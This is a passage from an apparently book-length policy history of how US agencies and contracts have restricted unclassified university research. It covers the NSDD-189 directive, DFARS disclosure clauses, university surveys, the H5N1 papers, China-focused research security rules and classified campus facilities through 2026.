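John Reece Roth lost the protection for fundamental research partly because he had signed a subcontract with export restrictions. After 2001, universities found similar restrictions in awards for much more ordinary work. Federal agencies and defense companies restricted this unclassified research by contract, usually by requiring researchers to get permission before they published or before a foreign student joined the project. NSDD-189 was supposed to prevent this, and senior officials repeatedly confirmed that it was still in force.

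### "Sensitive but unclassified"

The first confirmation of NSDD-189 came seven weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Harold Brown, a former secretary of defense, had written to the White House on behalf of a policy council worried about export controls on research. Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, replied on November 1 in a letter that the Association of American Universities (AAU) published as *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189*. She called the link between the free exchange of ideas and national security "undeniable." The administration planned to review the export rules that affected basic research, and Rice wrote that NSDD-189 "shall remain in effect" in the interim. Universities quoted her letter for years as a reaffirmation, although she had promised to keep the policy only until the review was done.

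Meanwhile, agencies were restricting more unclassified information. In March 2002 Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, told them to protect information that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, along with other sensitive material related to homeland security. Agencies labeled much of it "sensitive but unclassified." The label had no common legal definition, and agencies eventually used more than 100 such markings, each with its own handling rules. Officials could apply them without having classification authority or identifying any expected damage. In practice, the label revived the middle category that the Pentagon had given up for campus research in 1984.

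Federal agencies applied the label to university research through the terms of their awards. COGR and AAU's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008), a survey of 20 research universities, reproduces a clause from the Department of Homeland Security. The clause covered both information "resulting from" the award and information the department supplied, and it required a nondisclosure agreement that the department had approved. Under an award from the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, project staff had to provide fingerprints and undergo background checks.

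### The disclosure clause

The most common restriction was a standard Pentagon clause that predated the September 11 attacks. It was called "Disclosure of Information" and was number 252.204-7000 in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's purchasing rules. Under the 1991 version, a contractor could not release any unclassified information about the contract, or about any related program, unless the information was already public or the contracting officer had approved in writing. The contractor had to request approval at least 45 days before release and put a similar clause in every subcontract.

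Suppose the Army hires a company to build a sensor, and the company pays a university group to study the materials and includes the clause in the university's contract. When the group writes a paper, the professor sends it to the company, which forwards it to the contracting officer for approval. The clause sets no deadline for an answer and does not limit the reasons for refusing. The university also gives up the fundamental research exclusion in the export rules when it accepts the clause.

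Contracting officers were supposed to use the clause when a contractor would handle or produce unclassified information that might be unsuitable for release. Universities often found the clause in contracts that did not require it, according to *Restrictions on Research Awards*, the AAU/COGR Task Force's report on an earlier survey in 2004. COGR and AAU later suggested that contracting officers changed jobs often, varied in how well they knew the rules, and sometimes added restrictions to protect themselves. Dale Corson had worried about the same habit in 1982.

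### What the universities counted

The two surveys covered the same 20 universities, including MIT, Stanford, Michigan and Texas A&M. For each survey, the universities spent about six months recording "troublesome clauses" in federal awards and federally funded subcontracts. The task force left out classified contracts and research that companies funded with their own money, because NSDD-189 does not protect either.

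| | 2003–04 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure clause (DFARS 7000) | 47 | 44 |
| Other publication restrictions | 58 | 47 |
| Foreign national restrictions | 29 | 26 |
| Export control clauses | not counted separately | 26 |
| Other limits on access or sharing | 4 | 37 |
| **Total clauses** | **138** | **180** |
| Accepted as written | 40 | 38 |
| Renegotiated | 60 | 84 |
| Award refused | 15 | 16 |
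| Unresolved at the time of the report | 23 | 42 |

Universities that persisted usually got better terms. Of the clauses resolved by the time of each report, they renegotiated 52 percent in the first survey and 61 percent in the second. They refused the award in about one case in eight. A typical compromise replaced the sponsor's veto with 30 days to read and comment on a paper.

Negotiation was slow, however. In the first survey, 55 of the 74 cases with a recorded duration took more than a month, and 22 took more than three months. Before bidding on a Pentagon project, one university told its industrial partner that it would accept no limits on publication or foreign researchers, but the contract included both. After seven months the two sides agreed on publication, and the Pentagon then said that no foreigners could work on the project. The university was about to give up a subcontract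 worth millions of dollars. Such delays can leave a doctoral student without a salary or a thesis topic, even if the university eventually gets the terms it wants.

Universities were also less consistent than their official policies suggested. Nineteen of the 20 had a formal rule against accepting publication restrictions, yet in the first survey four of the 20 accepted the disclosure clause as written, including at least three with such a rule. Two universities accounted for 16 of the 18 acceptances. In 2007 all the acceptances came from three universities that had secure facilities and procedures for controlled work.

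The rise from 138 clauses to 180 is weak evidence that the government had become more restrictive. Restrictions on publication and foreign nationals fell slightly, and the whole increase came from the last two types. COGR and AAU thought agencies and companies were writing more explicit terms, but they acknowledged that better reporting and more experienced university staff might explain part of the rise. Neither survey counted all the awards the universities received, so they cannot show what share of research the clauses affected. Both surveys also came from organizations that represent universities in Washington. The surveys are still good evidence that the clauses were common and that Rice's letter had not stopped them.

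A March 2004 report by the Pentagon's inspector general may have helped cause the new export clauses. It recommended putting an export control clause in defense contracts. COGR's *Summary of University Concerns with DOD IG Report* objected that the recommendation ignored the exclusion for fundamental research, and predicted that many more such clauses would appear, especially in subcontracts from industry. In 2007, 16 of the 26 export clauses came from the Pentagon through companies, which fits the prediction but doesn't prove that the inspector general's report caused them.

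The second survey also found restrictions in eight grants and seven cooperative agreements. An agency making a grant is not buying a result for itself, so it has less reason to demand control over the findings. A State Department grant required 45 days' notice before the release of findings that might have "adverse effects on the public or the Federal agency." In 1991, in a case Stanford brought, a federal district court had found nearly identical language from the Department of Health and Human Services unconstitutional. The university that received the State Department grant negotiated a change. The 1991 ruling did not bind other courts, but it gave universities an argument that did not depend on NSDD-189.

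### The Carter memorandum

The Pentagon, directly or through its contractors, was the source of 70 percent of the clauses in the first survey and 66 percent in the second. In June 2008 John Young, its chief of acquisition, sent the military services a memorandum reminding them that NSDD-189 applied to them. AAU and COGR (2008) reported that the second survey had partly prompted the memorandum. Young's successor, Ashton Carter, issued a stronger version on May 24, 2010, to deal with what he called "residual issues."

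Carter gave officials a test based on the budget account that funded the research. All research paid for from the Pentagon's basic research account counted as "contracted fundamental research," whether a university or a company did it. So did research paid for from the applied research account, if a university did it on campus. Applied research lost this status only in "rare and exceptional" cases, when the work was very likely to reveal the performance of military systems or manufacturing methods unique and critical to defense, and the contract also recorded an agreement on restrictions.

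Carter also told officials how to manage such research:

- Program managers had to identify fundamental research before they invited proposals, and the invitation had to state that the Pentagon expected the work to be fundamental.
- Contracting officers could then use only terms suited to fundamental research. They were not to structure an award so that it became subject to export controls, or restrict publications or foreign researchers.
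- Exceptions needed approval from high-level managers.
- Restrictions in a company's contract were not to pass down to a university doing fundamental research under it.

The Federation of American Scientists (2010), which campaigns against excessive government secrecy, thought the memorandum might discourage habitual secrecy in military research. Carter's rule on subcontracts addressed the biggest problem found in the surveys. The Pentagon had put the disclosure clause directly into 15 awards in 2003–04 but only five in 2007, while the number of awards that received it through companies had risen from 31 to 37.

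But Young and Carter also widened the directive's main exception. NSDD-189 makes an exception only for statutes, and both memoranda added regulations and executive orders. Since the executive branch writes its own regulations and orders, it could now create an exception without asking Congress. The memoranda could not amend a presidential directive, but they were the instructions that contracting officers received.

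The Department of Defense did not change the clause itself until August 2013. The *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2013) added a third exception for information from a project that the contracting officer had determined in writing to be fundamental research. It also shortened the notice for other releases from 45 days to 10 business days. The sensor company's university partner could now publish without approval if the contracting officer had made this determination, preferably before the work began.

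One commenter asked the Department of Defense to presume that research it funded was fundamental unless an official found otherwise. The department replied that this might suit grants, but that research under contracts was often applied or advanced and could produce "the seed for future defense technologies." This is a poor reason to treat applied research differently, because NSDD-189 and Carter's memorandum both expressly include it in fundamental research. The default matters because busy contracting officers may not write a determination. Without one, a professor needs permission to publish, even if her work would easily qualify as fundamental.

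In February 2026, the Department of Defense replaced its rules on when officials should use the clause, according to its *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, so a university reviewing a new contract should check the current text.

### Controlled unclassified information

In May 2008 the White House told agencies to replace "sensitive but unclassified" and similar labels with a single category, controlled unclassified information (CUI). President Obama established the current system by executive order in November 2010, and the National Archives published detailed regulations in 2016.

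An agency may apply the CUI label only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits it to protect that kind of information. The agency does not have to show that disclosure would damage national security. The National Archives keeps a public list of the permitted categories, so officials can no longer invent their own. Recipients need a lawful government purpose but not a clearance. Foreigners are not automatically excluded, although an agency can add a marking that excludes them.

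Suppose the Navy gives a university group drawings of a valve, marked CUI, so that the group can study why the metal corrodes. The university must keep the drawings on a computer network that meets more than 100 security requirements. This is expensive but conflicts little with NSDD-189, because the drawings are the Navy's information and not a result of the research. The group may still be free to publish its measurements of the metal.

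The conflict arises if the Navy says the measurements are CUI too. Under NSDD-189 the Navy would have to classify them or cite a statute, but a CUI category may rest on a regulation or policy. Such a category would satisfy the wording of Carter's memorandum more easily than that of NSDD-189.

The Navy could also argue that the project is not fundamental research because researchers do not ordinarily publish results that a contract restricts. That argument is circular, because the Navy wrote the contract and corrosion researchers ordinarily publish this kind of work. But a university that signs loses its export exclusion even if the Navy should never have asked for the restriction, so its best chance to object is before it signs.

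The Pentagon gave contractors until the end of 2017 to secure the networks that held such information. The department, now called the Department of War, has since rearranged these rules, but its 2026 *Class Deviation* still requires contractors to protect covered information on their own systems and to report cyber incidents.

### The H5N1 papers

Contract clauses mostly restricted work that posed little danger if published, but in 2011 two teams of virologists wrote papers that might have been very dangerous. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Both teams wanted to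 learn whether the virus could start a pandemic. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund both teams, which submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

Kawaoka's work at Wisconsin was fundamental research under NSDD-189, so unless a statute applied, the United States government could restrict it only by classifying it. Classification would have come late and probably had no effect, because editors and reviewers already had the manuscripts, Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta, and his laboratory was in another country.

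In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Government officials passed the request to the authors and editors, who were legally free to refuse. Supporters of withholding the details argued that nobody could withdraw instructions for causing a pandemic once they were public. Opponents replied that health laboratories needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds and poultry, and that other scientists had to be able to check the work.

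The editors were willing to consider cuts if the government could get the full details to scientists who needed them, but nobody found a workable system. Export law was one obstacle, because the exclusion for published information would not have covered methods the authors withheld. The Commerce Department's control list includes dangerous strains of bird flu, so an American laboratory might have needed a license to send the missing methods to colleagues in Vietnam or Indonesia, where people were dying of H5N1. Withholding the details would have created the kind of semi-secret research that NSDD-189 was meant to rule out.

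In January 2012 leading influenza researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In March the board considered revised manuscripts and reversed itself, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to cause harm and that the mutations could help with surveillance. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained to NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce this result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

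Before Fouchier could send the revised paper to *Science*, in Washington, Dutch officials said that doing so would be an export of controlled technology under European Union rules. He applied for a license under protest and received it in late April. Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to establish that he had never needed one.

The EU regulation exempted "basic scientific research," defined as work done mainly to gain new knowledge and not primarily directed at a specific practical aim. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government, holding that the research had a practical aim and so did not qualify. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the work was basic research.

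The Haarlem judges applied a test of purpose, which American law deliberately avoids. Fouchier hoped his work would help countries prepare for a pandemic, and almost any research on a dangerous disease has a similar aim. That aim would not have mattered under the American test, which depends on openness. The American test is much easier for a scientist to apply, but it protects an open paper on dangerous methods as fully as a harmless one.

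The H5N1 case therefore shows a gap in NSDD-189, which relies on an official recognizing dangerous research early enough to classify it. The danger became a public issue only after the experiments had succeeded, when the government could do little except try persuasion. Nobody is known to have misused the papers, but that is only slight evidence that publishing them was safe, since misuse was always unlikely in any given year.

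American officials responded by moving the decision to an earlier stage. A policy of March 2012 required agencies to review life-science projects they funded that involved any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and might produce one of seven effects, such as making a disease spread more easily. If an agency could not reduce the risk enough by other means, it could ask the researchers to leave details out voluntarily, or it could classify the work in line with NSDD-189 or refuse to fund it. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for such proposals.

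Refusing to fund an experiment is consistent with NSDD-189 because it does not restrict the "conduct or reporting" of federally funded research. It also takes effect before there is a method to hide. But it works only if someone foresees what the experiment might produce, and it does not stop a scientist who can find money elsewhere.

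## Research security and competition with China, 2018–2026

Since 2018, American officials have worried less about what open research contains than about who the researchers are and who else pays them. Their main concern is China. Under rules Congress and federal agencies have written since then, a professor may still publish whatever she finds, but she can lose a federal grant because of a second job in Wuhan or a research partner at a university the government considers a security risk.

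Officials call these rules research security. Classification and export controls restrict information, whereas research security rules are meant to identify risky relationships and behavior among people who do federally funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025). Research security rules apply mainly to work whose results will eventually be public.

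Even when results will be published, a research partner may see the data months earlier or patent an idea first. The partner may also learn laboratory skills that no paper conveys, the kind of transfer the Bucy report warned about in 1976. Officials are especially concerned about talent recruitment programs, through which China's government and universities pay scientists abroad to work partly for them. Some of the contracts resemble ordinary visiting professorships, while others require the scientist to keep the arrangement secret.

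### The China Initiative

The government first relied on prosecutions. In November 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against economic espionage and trade secret theft for China's benefit. He also wanted prosecutors to pursue university researchers China had recruited to transfer technology.

Some cases involved spying. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of conspiring to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. But prosecutors usually charged professors with hiding Chinese jobs or money from a university, a funding agency or the tax authorities, and seldom with giving away secrets.

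Two of these cases ended in lasting convictions because the lies were clear. Charles Lieber, the chairman of Harvard's chemistry department, had a contract with Wuhan University of Technology worth up to $50,000 a month. A jury convicted him in December 2021 of making false statements to investigators and of tax offenses. He served two days in jail and six months of home confinement. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, pleaded guilty to making a false statement about his Chinese ties and was sentenced to 37 months in prison.

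Other prosecutions failed. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was accused of hiding a part-time post in Beijing from NASA, which by law may not spend its money on cooperation with China. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him. In January 2022 the government dropped its case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, after Energy Department officials said he had not been obliged to disclose the ties in question. A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts. The trial judge threw out three, and in July 2024 an appeals court reversed the last because his false statement could not have affected any agency's funding decision.

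In both the Hu and Tao cases, the trial judge rejected the fraud charges partly because the agencies had received the research they paid for. That argument is weaker since *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that fraud does not require a financial loss. Prosecutors also had difficulty because agencies had been vague about what their forms required. The prosecutions therefore show that hiding a foreign job often broke the rules without being a crime, but they provide little evidence of how much technology American professors gave to China.

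In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the Justice Department's China Initiative. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted about a quarter of all those charged. The conviction rate understates the government's success somewhat, since many cases were unfinished and some defendants were in China. Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the initiative in February 2022. He had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of bias, but he thought grouping the cases under one country's name had created a "harmful perception" that they did.

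Funding agencies had more effect on careers than the courts did. After 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote to universities about 246 scientists with possible undisclosed foreign ties, and by 2023, according to its own figures, 103 of them had lost their jobs. NIH did not have to prove intent to a jury, and universities that depended on its grants had good reason to act on its letters.

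### The two JASON studies

During the prosecutions, the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked JASON whether fundamental research itself needed new controls. NSF funds much of the country's basic research outside medicine, and JASON is a group of independent scientists who have advised the government on defense since the Cold War.

For the first study, in 2019, NSF asked JASON six questions. They covered the value of openness, whether some areas of fundamental research needed more control, what controls might suit particular kinds of information, and what good practice would look like. According to the research-data company Dimensions (2024), NSF wanted a report that academics could discuss freely, with specific security concerns detailed in a classified appendix.

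JASON accepted that some Chinese conduct violated the norms of open science, but it found the scale of the problem poorly defined. It advised NSF to treat a failure to disclose foreign ties as a breach of research integrity, which universities and agencies already knew how to investigate. It also advised against using controlled unclassified information (CUI) to restrict fundamental research at a level between open and classified. Scientists could not say clearly where such restrictions should begin, and the restrictions would discourage the foreign researchers American laboratories depended on.

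The Pentagon has dealt with the CUI problem differently, by creating contract procedures to ensure that it does not treat projects involving CUI as fundamental research, as the National Academies' *Confucius Institutes at U.S. Institutions of Higher Education* (2023) notes. This avoids imposing CUI rules on work that the Pentagon calls fundamental. But it also means that an official can take a project outside the protection of NSDD-189 by putting CUI into it.

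The second study, *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), addressed the narrower question of how to recognize sensitive work. NSF put this question to JASON after Congress required the agency to plan how to identify research areas that might involve controlled or classified information. JASON advised against keeping a list of sensitive fields because a field such as quantum science includes both abstract theory and sensors that might find submarines, and any list would soon be out of date. It recommended looking at individual projects as concerns arose and being cautious about limiting access.

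JASON concluded that the principles of NSDD-189 were still valid despite large changes since 1985. According to the Congressional Research Service, it found that civilian technology now mattered more to military power, that academic research was closer to commercial use, and that China was a serious technological competitor. These changes weaken the Corson panel's argument for "security by accomplishment," which assumed that the Soviets would be slow to use what they read. But they do not by themselves make controls worthwhile, because a fast competitor can also gain from delays to American research. JASON's recommendation therefore depended largely on its view that controls on fundamental research would be hard to define and burdensome to apply.

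NSF responded in June 2024 with a review process called TRUST, which it began testing on quantum proposals. Reviewers look at appointments, research support and missing disclosures, and eventually at whether a project has foreseeable national security uses.

### Disclosure, training and talent programs

The rules on disclosure became clearer after 2020. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 required all applicants for federal research awards to disclose their other funding. On January 14, 2021, the day the FBI arrested Chen, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which ordered agencies to strengthen and standardize disclosure requirements. NSPM-33 described much government-supported research as broadly shared and used the definition of fundamental research from NSDD-189 (White House, 2021). The Biden administration kept the memorandum in force.

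By February 2026, six major agencies used common disclosure forms, according to the AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats* (2026). Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must set up programs on cybersecurity, foreign travel, training and export controls. More than five years after NSPM-33, agencies had still not implemented the requirement that universities certify those programs.

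The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, best known for its subsidies to computer-chip factories, added a ban. Nobody may take part in a federally funded research project while belonging to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program." The definition has two parts:

- The program pays or rewards a researcher for doing one of nine things, such as handing over unpublished data without permission, recruiting other scientists or hiding the arrangement from her university.
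- Its sponsor is a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), an organization based in one, or an institution or program on a Pentagon list.

A paid summer of teaching in Beijing need not meet this definition if the contract contains none of the nine terms. Congress told agencies not to write policies that prohibit ordinary international collaboration. The law also requires researchers to take security training within the 12 months before they apply, and universities with NSF funding to report support of $50,000 or more from countries of concern. An older law requires universities to report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more to the Department of Education, as COGR's *Research Security Regulations* (2025) explains.

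### From a warning list to a funding ban

The Defense Department has gone further than the civilian agencies. In Section 1286 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019, Congress directed the department to help universities protect defense research from foreign influence. Later amendments required it to publish lists of foreign institutions and talent programs it considered threats. At first, the lists served mainly to warn American researchers.

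Congress then used the defense act for fiscal 2025 to bar the Pentagon from funding a university to conduct fundamental research in collaboration with a listed institution. Section 215 of the fiscal 2026 act extended the ban. An assistant secretary may waive the ban for a particular award in the interests of national security.

The ban became much more important on July 23, 2026, when the Pentagon updated the list. The list now includes 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to Thomson Reuters' *United States issues updated Section 1286 list of foreign institutions* (2026). The University of Illinois counted more than 25 additions. Many entries are military academies that few American professors would have worked with, but the additions include Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and some of its institutes. China's commerce ministry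 accused the United States of "baseless smearing," according to The Standard's *China says it will defend its research institutions after US sanctions list*.

The Pentagon had meanwhile added its own restrictions. In January 2026 Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, announced a memorandum, "Fundamental Research Security Initiatives and Implementation." According to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, Michael barred fundamental research funding for companies on the Section 1260H list, which names Chinese military companies operating in the United States. He also ordered a shared database of risk reviews and, where practicable, automated monitoring.

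AIP's *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026) reports that Michael barred funding for entities with a documented history of stealing patents or other intellectual property. Each year officials must check all fundamental research awards that carry security conditions, and at least a quarter of the rest.

In March the Department of War (2026) implemented the memorandum with a new version of its decision matrix, the table its officials use to judge a proposal's security risk. The matrix names 13 "Prohibited Entity Lists," up from four in the previous version. A university may not use Pentagon money for fundamental research in collaboration with an entity on any of these lists, or with equipment from such an entity.

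Those lists change often. On June 8 the Pentagon added 65 entities to the Section 1260H list and removed ten (WilmerHale, *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List*, 2026). The additions included the technology companies Alibaba and Baidu and the carmaker BYD (The Online Citizen, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to Chinese military firms list*, 2026).

### One application

Suppose a materials scientist in Ohio asks the Navy in October 2026 to fund a study of how ceramic coatings crack in extreme heat. She plans to publish everything. The Navy's reviewers like the science and select her proposal for a possible award, which triggers a security review.

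The review covers her and her co-investigator because the university has named them as essential to the project. It does not normally cover their doctoral students. Officials compare the disclosure forms with public evidence such as CVs, university websites and acknowledgments in published papers. For each of four factors, they decide whether the matrix prohibits the award, requires measures to reduce the risk, or requires nothing.

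The co-investigator held a Changjiang professorship, part of a Chinese talent program on the Pentagon's list, until 2023. Taking part in a malign program now would block the award. Because his participation ended less than five years ago, the Navy can fund the project if it requires protective measures.

The second factor is money. In 2022 a Chinese provincial government paid the professor $20,000 to organize a workshop. The matrix requires protective measures for funding of any amount from a country of concern in the past five years.

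Her patent history poses no problem. She invented a coating with an earlier federal grant, and her university filed for an American patent before filing elsewhere. The Navy would have had to require protective measures if the university had filed first in China, or if it had filed first in Germany and she had left the patent out of her proposal.

The fourth factor is the 13 lists. In 2023 she wrote a paper with a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which was not then on the Section 1286 list. The matrix uses the lists as they stand on the day of the review, so the paper now requires protective measures. In a June review, the Section 1286 list would not have been a reason to require them. If the co-author had been a doctoral student there, the paper would probably not count, because the matrix excludes students from its definition of affiliation. If she had named the Shanghai professor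 as a partner in the new project, the Navy could not have funded it without a waiver.

A researcher on a Navy project cannot use a furnace from a listed company for that project, but she can keep it for other work. Pentagon officials confirmed that the equipment ban applies to individual projects and only to future awards, according to Northwestern University's *Department of Defense Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*.

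The proposal therefore passes, subject to protective measures that officials choose case by case. The matrix states that co-authorship should not be a reason to reject a proposal. Officials might only ask her to report foreign travel, but some offices have demanded much more. The University of Rochester's *Federal Agency Risk Reviews of Fundamental Research Projects* reports that the Army Research Laboratory counts co-authorship and even joint conference panels as collaboration, and that it wants assurances that a researcher's current collaborations with institutions in rival countries will end.

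Nobody in this process reads a professor's results or asks to approve her papers, but she now has a strong reason to avoid Chinese co-authors in general, because she cannot know which universities the Pentagon will add to its list next year. A co-author's later change of employer can also cause trouble. Michigan State University's *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* advises professors to list a former student under the institution where the work took place. If they list his new employer and it is on a prohibited list, the paper will require protective measures.

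### The House committee's evidence and the universities' reply

The House Select Committee on China pushed for many of these changes. In September 2025 it reported that about 1,400 papers based on Pentagon-funded research, published between June 2023 and June 2025, involved Chinese collaborators. More than 700 of them involved institutions tied to China's defense research and industry, according to the committee's *ICYMI* (2026).

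The committee has also publicized individual cases. In February 2026, committee chairman John Moolenaar and Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who allegedly worked on NASA-funded research with a scientist from a Chinese university. The professor also held a post at a high-pressure research center belonging to the institute that designs China's nuclear weapons. Mayer Brown reports that about 58 of the professor's co-authored papers acknowledged Energy Department support, and that 31 of those were with the Chinese center.

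These figures are good evidence that the earlier safeguards allowed a lot of joint work with defense-linked institutions, but weaker evidence of harm. A count of papers does not show what the Chinese side learned beyond the published text, or what the American side learned in return. The committee's best argument is that scientists who write papers together usually share know-how about methods as well. To support it, the committee would need to show what skills or unpublished data passed between them in at least some of the 700 cases. Michael promised damage assessments of selected cases from the House reports, which might supply that evidence.

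Universities reply that they already have strict rules and that more would cost too much. The AAU supported many of the earlier laws, but in 2026 it warned Congress against requirements that were "duplicative, unnecessary, or counterproductive." In 2022 COGR estimated that new disclosure rules alone would cost research institutions more than $50 million in the first year. The average cost ranged from over $100,000 at smaller institutions to over $400,000 at larger ones. These estimates come from the universities themselves, and the sums are small compared with federal research spending.

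The possible loss of foreign-born scientists and engineers is a more serious objection. The Congressional Research Service, citing the Institute for Defense Analyses, reports that more than a fifth of American workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were born abroad. If suspicion drives even a small share of them away, the country could lose more knowledge than the rules protect. But nobody has measured that effect well either. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), the Pentagon official Jason Day spoke of an urgent need to understand the effects of research security policies, which his department tightened the following January.

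### Has the government narrowed NSDD-189?

Two statutes have reduced what NSDD-189 protects in one respect, the choice of research partners, without amending the directive. NSDD-189 lets agencies restrict the "conduct" of research, which includes choosing partners, only under a statute. Section 215 removes some of that choice, and because Congress wrote the restriction itself, it fits the directive's exception even on the narrowest reading. The law that keeps NASA from spending money on cooperation with China works in the same way.

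The rest of the Pentagon's ban has a weaker basis. The matrix cites department memoranda for the ban on all 13 lists and on equipment. Congress required several of the lists for other purposes, such as trade sanctions or government purchasing, and in doing so did not forbid an American professor to study ceramics with a furnace from a listed company.

The Pentagon's best defense is that it is only deciding what to fund. That is convincing when an agency turns down a proposal, as it was for dangerous flu experiments. It is less convincing when the agency funds the work and tells the professor which instruments she may use, because that restricts how she conducts unclassified fundamental research. Universities have the better argument under the wording of NSDD-189, but they have little way to enforce the directive, and few would risk their Pentagon funding over an instrument such as a furnace.

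The protection for publishing is intact. None of these measures lets an official block a paper, and the Pentagon's matrix repeats the Reagan definition of fundamental research. The export regulations still exclude the results of such research. How the exclusion applies to deemed exports is somewhat uncertain, because researchers lose it if they accept national security restrictions, and a ban on certain partners might count as one. But the Pentagon calls these projects fundamental, and the ban depends on a person's institution rather than nationality, so a Chinese student enrolled in Ohio can still work on the ceramics.

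Outside the Pentagon, agencies have mostly added conditions on funding alongside the directive. In December 2025, the Department of Agriculture adopted standard grant terms that cover training, disclosure, talent programs and foreign control. A university that wrongly certifies compliance with such terms may face a civil fraud suit under the False Claims Act. In August 2025, President Trump ordered the White House budget office to revise the government-wide grant rules so that agencies could end discretionary awards for convenience. That power would make it riskier for a university to resist a new condition in the middle of a project.

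The SAFE Research Act, which grew out of the House committee's findings, would have gone much further by denying federal science funding to researchers with recent ties to institutions in rival countries. University associations opposed it, and Congress left it out of the fiscal 2026 defense act.

Congress also left out an amendment that would have made universities keep track of former researchers who had worked on Pentagon-funded research related to items under dual-use export controls. Universities would have had to report to the Commerce Department if a former employee later worked with a designated foreign entity, and the researchers would have had to report on themselves for a set period. These requirements could have applied even to researchers who had published all their results openly.

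A third proposal, the Protecting American Research and Talent Act, was introduced in both houses in September 2025 and was still pending in March 2026, according to Mayer Brown. It would bar every federal agency from funding fundamental research that a university conducts with institutions on the Section 1286 list, or with any Chinese university that does research in support of national defense. If it became law, a biologist with an NIH grant would face the same ban on partners as a professor with Navy funding. The restriction would also have the statutory basis that NSDD-189 requires.

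## Classified work at universities today

Universities still do classified work, although since the 1970s most have kept it out of their ordinary laboratories. Some ban it on campus, some run a separate laboratory for it, and some build a secure room. The University of Michigan cut its ties to the Willow Run Laboratories in 1972. It now plans a building where scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, would do classified computing next to an open university center.

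### Wisconsin's ban

Under a 2005 policy, the University of Wisconsin–Madison refuses research on its campus if the work is classified, if an outsider must approve the results before publication, or if members of the university cannot take part. Officials may not single out foreign students or scholars. Nearly the same conditions disqualify a project from the fundamental research exclusion under the export rules, so a project that complies with the policy will usually keep the exclusion. The ban covers companies as well as the government, unlike the rule that Michigan's Regents adopted in 1972. The policy appears in the appendices to the university's *University Committee Faculty Working Group on Classified Research Final Report* (2015).

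The vice chancellor for research can grant exceptions, but they are supposed to be "very rare." The research must be critically important to the university's mission and serve "a demonstrable greater good." Otherwise the university must turn the project down or consider moving it off campus. The ban is therefore partly a rule about location, since a professor might be able to do the same secret work off campus.

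In March 2014 faculty leaders began to reconsider the policy. Michael Bernard-Donals, who chaired the faculty's University Committee, asked a working group to recommend when classified research belonged on campus, how to keep it confidential during safety reviews, and which students should take part. He invited Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose bird flu paper had caused trouble two years earlier, to join the group, but Kawaoka is not on the final list of members.

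Bernard-Donals was more favorable to classified research than the 2005 policy, under which a classified project needs a special justification. In his letter, he wrote that the campus had a long history of such work and gave the example of military cryptography that banks later adopted. He treated classified research more as a normal activity for which Wisconsin, unlike many other universities, had no detailed guidelines.

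### Separate laboratories and secure rooms

The same appendices list seven university-affiliated laboratories, at six universities, that do classified research. The best known are MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, each of which employs several thousand people. Georgia Tech, Penn State and Rochester have others. The list also includes Los Alamos, which has been tied to the University of California since the 1940s.

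A separate laboratory lets a university accept large secret contracts without closing its classrooms or ordinary laboratories to anyone. In 2002, MIT's faculty committee on secrecy recommended that MIT do no classified research on campus and that no student need a clearance for thesis work. The university still employs the laboratory's staff and is responsible for their work, so some of its own officials need clearances.

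The University of Idaho wants to build a 3,360-square-foot "Top Secret Facility" for its College of Engineering in Moscow, where researchers would study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure with government agencies and national laboratories. The university's current buildings are not designed for classified work, which limits the projects its researchers can accept. In August 2026 the state board of education approved the project as a capital request for fiscal 2028, according to The Spokesman-Review's *University of Idaho projects go forward with state approval*. The university is asking the state for $5.6 million of the $8.3 million cost.

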